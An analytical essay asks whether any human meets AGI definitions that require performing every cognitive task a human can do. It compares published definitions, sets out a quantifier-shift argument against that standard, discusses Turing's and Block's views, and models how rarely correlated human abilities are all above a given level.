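# Does any human meet the all-tasks standard for general intelligence?

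## What the all-tasks standard says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine, still hypothetical in most accounts, whose intelligence is as broad and flexible as a human's. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. People disagree about what a machine must do to qualify as AGI, and some definitions are demanding. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on games and machine learning, describes AGI as the intelligence of a machine that can perform "any intellectual task that a human can". Definitions like this one set an all-tasks standard, which requires a generally intelligent system to perform well on every cognitive task humans can do.

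Suppose a celebrated surgeon cannot read music or prove a theorem. Both are cognitive tasks that humans can do, so under a literal reading of the definition, the surgeon lacks general intelligence. That is an odd conclusion about someone who diagnoses illness, runs a team, argues about politics and learned a second language at forty. *Learning to Play* comes close to raising this difficulty when it adds, a few lines later, that very few humans are equally good at all kinds of intelligence. Whether the definition has this result depends on details that its short wording leaves open.

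### The three settings of a definition

A definition of this kind has to specify a list of tasks, a level of performance on each task, and a comparator, which is the human or group whose performance sets the standard. Most definitions leave at least one of these implicit. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The conditions belong with the level, since a person with a reference library and a year to practise performs better than the same person with neither.

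In the surgeon's case, the list covers every task that any human can do, and the comparator for each task is someone who can do it, such as a musician for the score or a mathematician for the theorem. The required level is vague ("can perform"), but she fails at any level above zero. Changing the list, the comparator or the level one at a time shows how much each matters.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different comparator. It defines an AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and explicitly not a superhuman aggregate of everything such adults know between them. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. The new comparator shortens the task list. The musical items ask for keeping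 a beat and judging simple patterns, and the mathematical abilities run from arithmetic to calculus, so the surgeon again has a chance of meeting the standard. She might still lose a few points, since the sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the definition requires 100%.

The required level matters just as much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then placing the system within the human distribution on each of ten mental faculties. Among the profiles it describes, one lies above the sample median on all ten faculties and another lies at the 99th percentile on all ten. If people's scores on the ten faculties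 were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on every faculty (one half to the tenth power). Human scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true share is larger, though still less than half. Hardly anyone would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems, includes a scale whose top two levels differ mainly in coverage. A level-four agent operates successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains, and a level-five agent can perform the entire suite of tasks. Level five is the all-tasks standard, and the surgeon fails it. Whether she reaches level four depends on how narrowly the domains are defined. She fails in two of perhaps a dozen if music and mathematics each count as one domain, but in most of them if every instrument, language and branch of mathematics counts separately.

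### Where the wording comes from

The earliest definitions of AGI were less demanding than the all-tasks standard. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a person's intelligence. His examples include running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. This scope is broad but limited, and Gubrud did not require the systems to be conscious or to have any other competence that their application did not strictly need. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem to cover operations of every kind.

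The term reached wider use by another route. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, traces the term's popularity to researchers who thought that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided people pursuing a system that could do everything humans could do from people whose work supposedly didn't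 count.

The book, published in 2007, set a lower standard. In its opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel want software that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains. They also want it to solve general problems without restriction to a domain "in the same sense that a human can", and to learn from its environment and its teachers. The surgeon easily meets this standard. Goertzel later called the word "general" problematic because every real intelligence will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

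Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed a test closer to the all-tasks standard, though he wrote about "human-level AI" and did not use the term AGI. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes from his 2005 proposal for an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's sample of jobs from an American job listing included paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, small engine repairer and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too hard, and answered, "After all, humans do all of those things."

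Humans collectively do all of these jobs, but few if any roofer's helpers are also geographers and paralegals. Nilsson put the test to "AI programs" in the plural, so a thousand specialised programs could in principle pass it together. But he argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs. A single system would then have to qualify for the whole list, and few if any individual humans do. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks the employment test as apparently harder than holding a convincing conversation, making coffee in a stranger's house or earning a university degree. The essay calls the test a bit "unfair", because probably no single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs, but adopts it anyway as a working definition.

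OpenAI's 2018 Charter also focuses on paid work, but covers most of it rather than all, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter was still on the company's website in August 2026. However, heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) that the principles published that April by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, give AGI less prominence.

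Over the same years, the standard came to include fewer physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. They came to cover cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. They now largely exclude physical jobs such as Nilsson's example of a roofer's helper.

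### How strict the definitions are

Present-day definitions often set the all-tasks standard with the word "any". *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer by Bergmann and Downie (2024), opens with a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, defends the strict reading as the reasonable one and criticizes businesses for setting a much lower bar when they promise AGI within a few quarters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the slightly softer wording "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", as quoted in a collection of definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026).

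The table runs roughly from the widest coverage to the narrowest.

| Definition | Tasks covered | Level and comparator | All-tasks standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Play* | Any intellectual task a human can do | Can perform it; no particular human specified | Yes |
| Bergmann and Downie | Any task | Match or exceed "human beings" | Yes |
| *Defining AI Agents*, level five | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks | Can fulfil them | Yes |
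| Hassabis, in Goldfeder and colleagues | Pretty much any cognitive task | Can do it; no particular human specified | Nearly |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Usable in place of a human intelligence | No |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Outperform "humans" | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of ability | Match or exceed a well-educated adult | No |
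| Pennachin and Goertzel | A variety of problems in a variety of domains | General in the sense that a human is | No |

Half of these definitions, including the two from the term's early history and the one in OpenAI's Charter, are clearly weaker than the all-tasks standard, so an objection to "every task" does not necessarily apply to them. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme of levels is even weaker at its lower end. According to Scientific American, a system counts as "emerging AGI" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks, and the chatbots of the time qualified. The scheme did not specify how many tasks a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow.

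However, a definition that covers fewer tasks is not always easier for a person to meet. OpenAI's definition covers only "most" work but requires the system to outperform humans at it. If "humans" means the people who do each job for a living, the surgeon would have to beat accountants at accounting, paralegals at paralegal work, and so on across more than half of the economy. She would fall about as far short of that as she does of the all-tasks standard.

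Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish definitions that require a system to do the tasks already from definitions that require it to be able to learn them. They sort definitions by scope too, and their widest category, "anything", is not limited to what humans can do. Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", which covers every computable environment, belongs in this category and is stricter than the all-tasks standard.

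Small differences in wording can change people's answers a lot. In October 2023, a survey asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and Bergmann and Downie report that the respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Aguilera Briones notes that the 50% date for the full automation of labour was 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, it seems they could also do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably reflects how people interpreted the two questions.

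### Two other ideas that share the vocabulary

Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" long before AI researchers did, and they meant something different by it. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this pattern to a common factor, which they call *g*. Goertzel considered the echo of *g* one of the strengths of the name AGI. But *g* is a statistical summary of how people's scores vary together. It ranks people against one another, and a person with a very high *g* may still be unable to read music. Its standing is also disputed. The psychologist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that the tests behind it capture current cultural values and circumstances, and Alison Gopnik, also a psychologist, denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".

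The MIRI essay illustrates how much the two ideas differ with a thought experiment in which engineers combine many narrow programs into one "Kludge AI" and run copies of it on computers of different power. Copies with more hardware would do better at many tasks, so scores on different tasks would correlate, and a statistician could extract something like *g* from them. Yet the Kludge AI might be unable to apply what it learned in one domain to another or to cope with an unfamiliar problem, and on the essay's account it would not have general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues take their catalogue of separate abilities from the psychologists' research and weight the areas equally, but their definition does not require the scores to correlate.

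Some writers treat AGI as the same thing as superintelligence, which usually means an intellect far beyond any human's. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University on future war, defines "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, whose *Nature* essay with three colleagues argues that current language models already have general intelligence, thinks this confusion distorts the whole debate. He told Erika Johnson, who reported on the *Nature* essay for the University of California, that people wrongly expect an AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no individual human can do.

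The all-tasks standard makes it easy to confuse AGI with superintelligence. A machine that did every cognitive task as well as the people who are good at it would have a wider range of abilities than anyone who has ever lived, even if it beat nobody at their own speciality. Bergmann and Downie try to separate the two ideas, explaining that a machine with the intelligence of an average, unremarkable human being would be an AGI but not a superintelligence. But their opening definition includes the words "across any task", and an average human being does not meet it.

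## The argument that the standard would exclude every human

The mismatch between "across any task" and an average human being is the basis of a short argument against the all-tasks standard:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. No human performs well on every cognitive task that humans can do.
3. So general intelligence does not require performing well on every cognitive task that humans can do.

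The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. A single example of something that has general intelligence but lacks some ability refutes the claim that general intelligence requires that ability. Any human is such a counterexample to the all-tasks standard, because she has general intelligence by the first premise and does badly on at least one task by the second.

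The second premise, that no human has mastered every cognitive task, is stronger than the argument needs. If ordinary people have general intelligence, the surgeon who can't read music is enough to refute the standard. Suppose historians found a polymath who had mastered every cognitive task of her day. The second premise would be false, but a defender of the standard would still have to hold that she had general intelligence and her neighbours did not. The argument depends mainly on whether people with obvious gaps count as generally intelligent.

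Some researchers think humans are not generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues partly because human cognition is, in their view, "not general in any meaningful way". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues similarly, on formal grounds, that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks, and that people routinely fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. On this view, a standard that excludes every human is correct to do so. The argument that the standard would exclude every human therefore only works against people who hold the all-tasks standard and also consider humans generally intelligent, as anyone who defines AGI by what humans can do naturally might.

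The second premise is harder to deny, but it can be changed to cover what a person can learn instead of what she can do now. The surgeon can't read music, but she could learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) words the learning-based definition as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can learn, given a reasonable amount of experience. The word "any" is ambiguous here too. The surgeon could perhaps learn any one of a thousand skills if she worked at it, but she wouldn't live long enough to learn them all, so whether she passes depends on whether the test is one new task or the whole list.

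Applying the conclusion to machines requires the further premise that the "general intelligence" in "artificial general intelligence" is the same thing that humans have. Someone who uses "AGI" purely as the name of an engineering target can reject that premise and still accept everything the argument says about people.

### The version by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks

Chen and his co-authors Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks use the argument in their 2026 *Nature* essay. They think general intelligence does not require perfection, universal mastery, a human-like way of thinking, or abilities beyond the human range. They reject universal mastery because no individual can do every cognitive task, and perfection because few people know even their own speciality perfectly. Chen's summary, which refers to large language models (LLMs), is that "insofar as individual humans possess general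 intelligence, current LLMs do too". This goes further than the argument, because removing a requirement that humans fail doesn't show that a language model meets the remaining ones. To show that, the essay relies on a separate account of breadth and depth.

The four authors openly assume the first premise. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes them as writing, "We assume, as we think Turing would have done, that humans have general intelligence." They call the opposite view coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. Easwaran thinks this assumption is the important step, and he isn't convinced that Turing would have agreed with it. Alan Turing was the mathematician whose 1950 paper on thinking machines began much of this debate. He had an exact idea of universality for computers, in which one machine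 can do whatever any other can, given a description of it. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence.

The essay supports the assumption with clear examples. Humans are "paradigm examples of general intelligence", and a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. People can agree about such cases without agreeing on a threshold, which the authors think would be arbitrary. This seems a reasonable way to fix the meaning of a disputed term. If a definition of "bird" left out sparrows, most people would conclude that the definition was wrong. However, the argument won't persuade Goldfeder and colleagues, who think people are wrong to treat humans as an example of general intelligence.

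The authors also compare humans with octopuses. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and a human can't, yet nobody thinks less of human intelligence for that. The all-tasks standard doesn't require this ability, since it covers only tasks that humans can do. The comparison is a better objection to the wider definitions that cover "anything".

To show that general intelligence doesn't require a body, they also imagine a bodiless alien who communicates by radio, and point out that people would call it intelligent. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, replies that the essay starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". If motor control is one of those tasks, the alien may be intelligent without meeting the definition. Will Conner adds that the example moves from "intelligent" to "generally intelligent"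 without argument. Both objections seem fair, but neither affects the numbered argument, whose counterexamples are ordinary people.

### Two readings of "tasks a human can do"

Part of the difficulty comes from ambiguous wording in the definitions. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) quotes David Krueger, who runs the organisation Evitable, describing AGI as an AI "able to do anything a human can". On one reading, the standard includes every task that at least one human can do. It then covers every specialist's speciality, so no individual can meet it. On the other reading, "a human" means one person, and the standard includes only the tasks that person can do. Every human meets this second standard, since it asks of each person only what they can already do.

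People who slide from one reading to the other make a mistake that logicians call a quantifier shift. Write D(h, t) for "human h does task t well". Then compare:

- ∀t ∃h D(h, t): for every task, there is some human who does it well.
- ∃h ∀t D(h, t): there is some human who does every task well.

Even if every task has some human who does it well, it doesn't follow that one human does every task well. The Fallacy Files' *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy* gives the example that everyone has a mother, but no woman is the mother of everyone. *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, a university handout, gives the example that every class has a teacher, but no teacher teaches every class. The reverse inference is valid, because if one person does every task well, then every task has someone who does it well.

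Three people and three tasks are enough to show the difference.

| | Diagnose an illness | Converse in a second language | Read a musical score | All three tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Violinist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Family doctor who plays the cello | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| At least one of them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row describes a composite human who combines the best of the other three. Nilsson defends his employment test by saying that humans do all of those jobs, which is true of a composite like this one but not of any human in the rows above.

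Each person in the table fails only one task, and two out of three people can do each task. So limiting the list to tasks that most people can do doesn't guarantee that anyone can do them all. The effect is larger with more tasks. If each of a hundred people fails only one of a hundred tasks, and no two people fail the same one, then 99% of them can do each task but nobody can do all hundred.

Groups do much better than their members. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay that denies that humans are general intelligences, concedes that people with computers, and people in societies and organisations, come closer than individuals do. But if groups and tools count, it is unclear what humans can't do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives the extreme case, which is that humans could in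 principle perform any task at a superintelligent level by first building a superintelligence and then asking it to do the task. The report excludes this case by placing AGI at roughly the level of the median individual today.

### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) dealt with a related problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, when critics dismissed machines for limitations that humans might share. He proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His sample dialogue includes some failures. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying he never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, he takes about thirty seconds to answer 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. He does solve a chess problem. Turing uses the dialogue to illustrate the game's advantages, so he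 evidently didn't think a good witness had to be good at everything.

Turing said that his imitation game doesn't penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

Turing also considered an objection from mathematical logic. For any digital computer of the kind he discussed, there are questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer, and some people took this as proof of a disability that human minds don't have. Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine does. A person who finds a question that a machine can't answer correctly has beaten only that machine, and is not "triumphing simultaneously over all machines". There could be a cleverer human for every machine without any one human being cleverer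 than all machines.

He made a similar reply to the complaint that machines never do anything really new. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work did not come from what their teachers taught them, or from well-known general principles.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto from thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing could have made this kind of reply by pointing out that very few people have composed a concerto, but he answered only the part about feelings.

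In these replies, Turing was asking whether machines can think, not defining general intelligence. A limitation that humans share can't by itself show that a machine doesn't think, but the machine may fail for some other reason.

### How much the argument rules out

The argument is strongest against a standard that requires expert performance on every task. People spend years becoming expert in one or two fields, and nobody thinks they lack general intelligence because they aren't expert in the others. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

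Even a standard that required only competence on every task would exclude most adults, because they lack most skills that take special training. A surgeon who can't read a musical score, for example, would fail. One such gap is enough, however evenly people perform on tests of tasks that need no training.

It is harder to assess whether people meet a standard of competence on *almost* every task, which is the definition Chen and his co-authors start from. The answer depends on how finely one divides the tasks, as it does for the level-four agents in *Defining AI Agents*. On the one-person reading of "a human", the problem disappears, because the surgeon can do almost everything on her own list. So the four authors need either that reading or a fairly coarse list of tasks. Otherwise, their own argument would count against their starting definition.

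Even the median standard would exclude many people. By definition, half of people fall below the median on any given task, and roughly half would fall below it on most tasks if "most" means a bare majority. If those people have general intelligence, median performance on most tasks can't be a requirement for it, though it may still be a useful milestone for machines.

One objection is that hardly anyone holds the strictest version of the standard. This is largely right, since only three of the eight definitions compared earlier clearly set the all-tasks standard. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Most researchers would already agree with an argument that refuted only the demand for universal expertise.

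But people don't always use the careful definitions. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, the "any intellectual task" definition is the most common one in popular discussion. People can also rely on the all-tasks standard without stating it. Someone who argues that a system isn't an AGI because it can't do a particular task, without explaining why that task matters more than others, is assuming that every task is required.

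The claim that AGI already exists can be just as vague. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's GPT-6 Astra model that he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Without either, a critic who finds a task the model can't do can't tell whether it refutes their claims.

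### Maudlin's look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, makes a different objection to the definition Chen and his co-authors start from. In principle, a large enough look-up table could handle any task that consists of typed inputs and outputs by storing a suitable output for every possible input. Maudlin thinks that nobody would call such a system intelligent, and that only its programmers were intelligent.

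In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence from the interrogator, it repeats the search with the whole exchange so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that programmers could in principle extend the method to a robot with every behavioural capacity that humans have, because a being with digital senses could receive only finitely many different inputs in a given time.

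Maudlin's objection is about whether performance is *sufficient* for general intelligence, while the numbered argument is about whether performance on every task is *necessary*. The surgeon has general intelligence without doing every task, so doing every task isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because the look-up table does every task without having general intelligence. Maudlin's objection is therefore compatible with the numbered argument and doesn't support the all-tasks standard. If Block is right about the robot, it would meet even the strictest version of that standard. Adding tasks to exclude unintelligent machines would exclude more people but still not the table.

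Turing also separated the two questions. He admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Block explains in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that Turing thereby gave up the claim that passing the test is necessary for intelligence but kept the claim that it is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* attributes a weaker claim to him, that a machine's ability to hold a conversation with us gives us good grounds for thinking it intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's own argument, replying that the problem with his machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in the processes behind it. If so, the right behaviour might be sufficient, but the example of the surgeon would still show that doing every task isn't necessary.

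Maudlin does have a good answer to a related complaint in the *Nature* essay, that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide. Maudlin replies that the origin of the behaviour is part of the evidence. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she knows that someone has been making convincing imitations. So it can be reasonable to give a machine more tests than anyone would give a person. But this is a rule about evidence, and it doesn't imply that a machine must pass every test to have general intelligence.

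### Ways out

One response is to accept the conclusion and lower the standard to one that people can meet, such as the breadth of a typical adult's abilities. This keeps humans as the model of general intelligence, but someone has to decide which adult is typical and which tasks to include. *The Relativity of AGI* objects that people differ too much in culture, education and access to tools for "human" to be a well-defined basis for comparison.

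One could also keep the all-tasks standard as a target for machines. This is consistent with the argument as long as nobody calls a machine less general than a person because it falls short.

A third response is to change what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning because they provide a natural measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, still define generality by performance, but as performing comprehensively up to some level of difficulty. They measure capability separately, so someone who could do every easy task and no hard ones would be very general but not very capable. Whether this helps the surgeon depends on what makes a task difficult. Reading a simple tune is easy for anyone with training,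 so if training doesn't count towards difficulty, she fails a task near the bottom of the scale.

The last option is to give up the concept, or at least its central role. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to using it as the field's main goal, and Goldfeder and colleagues would replace it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have said that similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers brains "extremely general" even though they can't do everything, so he accepts the first premise of the numbered argument. His own definition includes the phrase "pretty much any cognitive task", which must then be read in a way that lets humans meet the standard.

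## How uneven human abilities are

Whether anyone can do "pretty much any cognitive task" depends partly on how often people who are good at one task are also good at others. People who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others, which is the pattern behind *g*, and this makes people look fairly general. But it doesn't mean that anyone does well on every test, and with a few assumptions we can calculate how rare such people are.

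### How strongly abilities go together

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the largest check on Spearman's finding, published in 1993 by the American psychologist John Carroll. He re-analysed more than 400 sets of test scores, including some from researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. In every study the scores correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for around 40% of the differences between people. If a general factor accounts for 40% of the variance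 on every test, and nothing else connects the tests, each pair of tests correlates at 0.4.

The tendency for abilities to correlate positively is strong, but it has exceptions. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) point out in *g versus c* that the data archive behind Carroll's work contains many individual correlations that are low, zero or even negative.

Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task does it make you*, compared 62 tasks, an unusually wide range. The correlation was positive for 98% of the 1,891 pairs of tasks and averaged 0.41. Even the task most weakly related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them. However, the typical participant did only six or seven tasks, so the researchers had to piece the correlations together from different people. Nobody did all 62, though results from someone who had would be the best evidence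 on whether any human meets the all-tasks standard.

The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Warne and Burningham found that the first factor explained almost half of the variance on average in non-Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* describes 217 Ecuadorian adults who took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between them were positive and large.

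How strongly abilities correlate depends on the tasks, though. In *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, a study of children and adults, only a slight majority of the correlations were positive and fewer than half reached 0.1. The researchers deliberately included some tasks they expected to have little to do with reasoning ability. A list of every cognitive task humans can do would presumably include many like these.

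Measurement error complicates the numbers further. A person's score on a test reflects luck and concentration as well as ability, and this noise makes two abilities look less related than they are. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in the *Technical Supplement* to their meta-analysis of correlations among broad abilities, keep simple correlations apart from statistical estimates that allow for the noise, because the two aren't comparable. The usual correction is

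observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B),

where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that isn't noise. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.4. So 0.5 is a reasonable round figure for the abilities themselves, and 0.3 is a reasonable figure for a more varied list.

A correlation of 0.5 is substantial. Someone two standard deviations above average on one ability (about the top 2%) will on average be one standard deviation above average on another (about the top 16%). Two thirds of the people who beat the median on the first ability also beat it on the second, but the share who beat the median on every ability shrinks as more abilities are added.

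### The arithmetic of being good at everything

At a correlation of exactly 0.5, the share of people above the median on every ability has a neat answer. Let Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and let a person's score on ability i be

Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀)/√2.

Dividing by √2 gives each score a standard deviation of 1. The scores correlate because they all contain Z₀, and the correlation between any two is 0.5. The median score is 0, so the person is above the median on ability i exactly when Zᵢ is greater than Z₀. She is above it on all n abilities when Z₀ is the smallest of the n + 1 draws. The draws are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the probability that she is above the median on every ability is 1/(n + 1).

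For ten abilities that is 1 in 11, or about 9%, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the abilities were unrelated. For a hundred abilities it is about 1%.

The same reasoning applies to people who are above the median on most abilities. The number of abilities on which a person is above the median equals the number of draws larger than Z₀, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n. With ten abilities, 9% of people are above the median on all of them, 9% on none, and 82% on some. Allowing one exception doubles the share who pass, from 9% to 18%. With a hundred abilities, allowing ten exceptions raises it from 1% to 11%. The share of people who can meet a standard of "almost all cognitive tasks" therefore depends heavily on how many exceptions "almost" allows.

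Other correlations and other thresholds need an integral. Write each score as

Xᵢ = √ρ · G + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ,

where ρ is the correlation, G is a general factor that affects all of a person's scores, and Eᵢ is specific to ability i. G and the Eᵢ are independent standard normal variables. If a person's general factor is g, her chance of scoring above a threshold t on any one ability is Φ((√ρ · g − t)/√(1 − ρ)), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. Once g is fixed, the abilities are independent, so her chance on all n is that number to the nth power. Averaging over everyone gives

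P = ∫ φ(g) [Φ((√ρ · g − t)/√(1 − ρ))]ⁿ dg,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of g. Statisticians have studied this quantity for a long time. Ruben, in *An Asymptotic Expansion for a Class of Multivariate Normal Integrals*, a paper from 1961, noted that it also gives the distribution of the largest of n scores. When the threshold is the median, its name is an "orthant probability", and Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*, derive bounds on it for large n.

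The table gives the share of people who reach each level on every ability.

| Level on every ability | Number of abilities | Uncorrelated | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the bottom 5% | 10 | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| Above the bottom 5% | 100 | 0.6% | 25% | 44% |
| Above the median | 10 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| Above the median | 100 | Practically nobody | 0.04% | 1.0% |
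| In the top 1% | 10 | Practically nobody | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 106,000 |
| In the top 1% | 100 | Practically nobody | 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in 40 million |

Because abilities are correlated, many people are at least adequate across a wide range of them. At a correlation of 0.5, almost half of all people are above the bottom 5% on every one of a hundred abilities, while almost no one would be if the abilities were unrelated. Being in the top 1% on every ability is still very rare. For ten abilities, the model implies that about 9 people in a million manage it, or about 75,000 in a world of eight billion. For a hundred abilities, it implies about 200 people worldwide.

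I wouldn't take the last figure literally, because the model's assumptions are weakest there. That figure comes almost entirely from people whose general factor is about five to six standard deviations above average, and nobody has tested whether the bell curve holds that far out. The model also uses one correlation for every pair of abilities at every ability level. Detterman (1989), in *Correlations of mental tests with each other and with cognitive variables*, found that the correlations are highest in groups with low IQs. If they are weaker among able people, uniform excellence is rarer than the table shows.

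A more basic limit is that the model describes aptitudes everyone has to some degree, like memory or reasoning, while many tasks depend on skills that some people don't have at all. Most people can't read any Hungarian, for example, so the median score is zero and anyone who can read a little is above it. People also have limited time for skills that take years to learn, which can lower the correlation between those skills or even make it negative.

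### What happens when healthy people take many tests

Studies of real people fit the model fairly well. Schretlen and colleagues (2003) took 32 scores on 15 tests from each of 197 healthy adults and calculated the gap between each person's best and worst score. The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations, and two thirds of the participants had a gap of more than three. Three standard deviations is roughly the distance between the 7th percentile and the 93rd, so a typical healthy adult can be near the bottom of the population on one test and near the top on another.

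The model predicts large gaps like this, so they need no special explanation. If 32 scores correlate at about 0.35, the expected gap between a person's best and worst scores is about 3.3 standard deviations, and at 0.5 it is still about 2.9.

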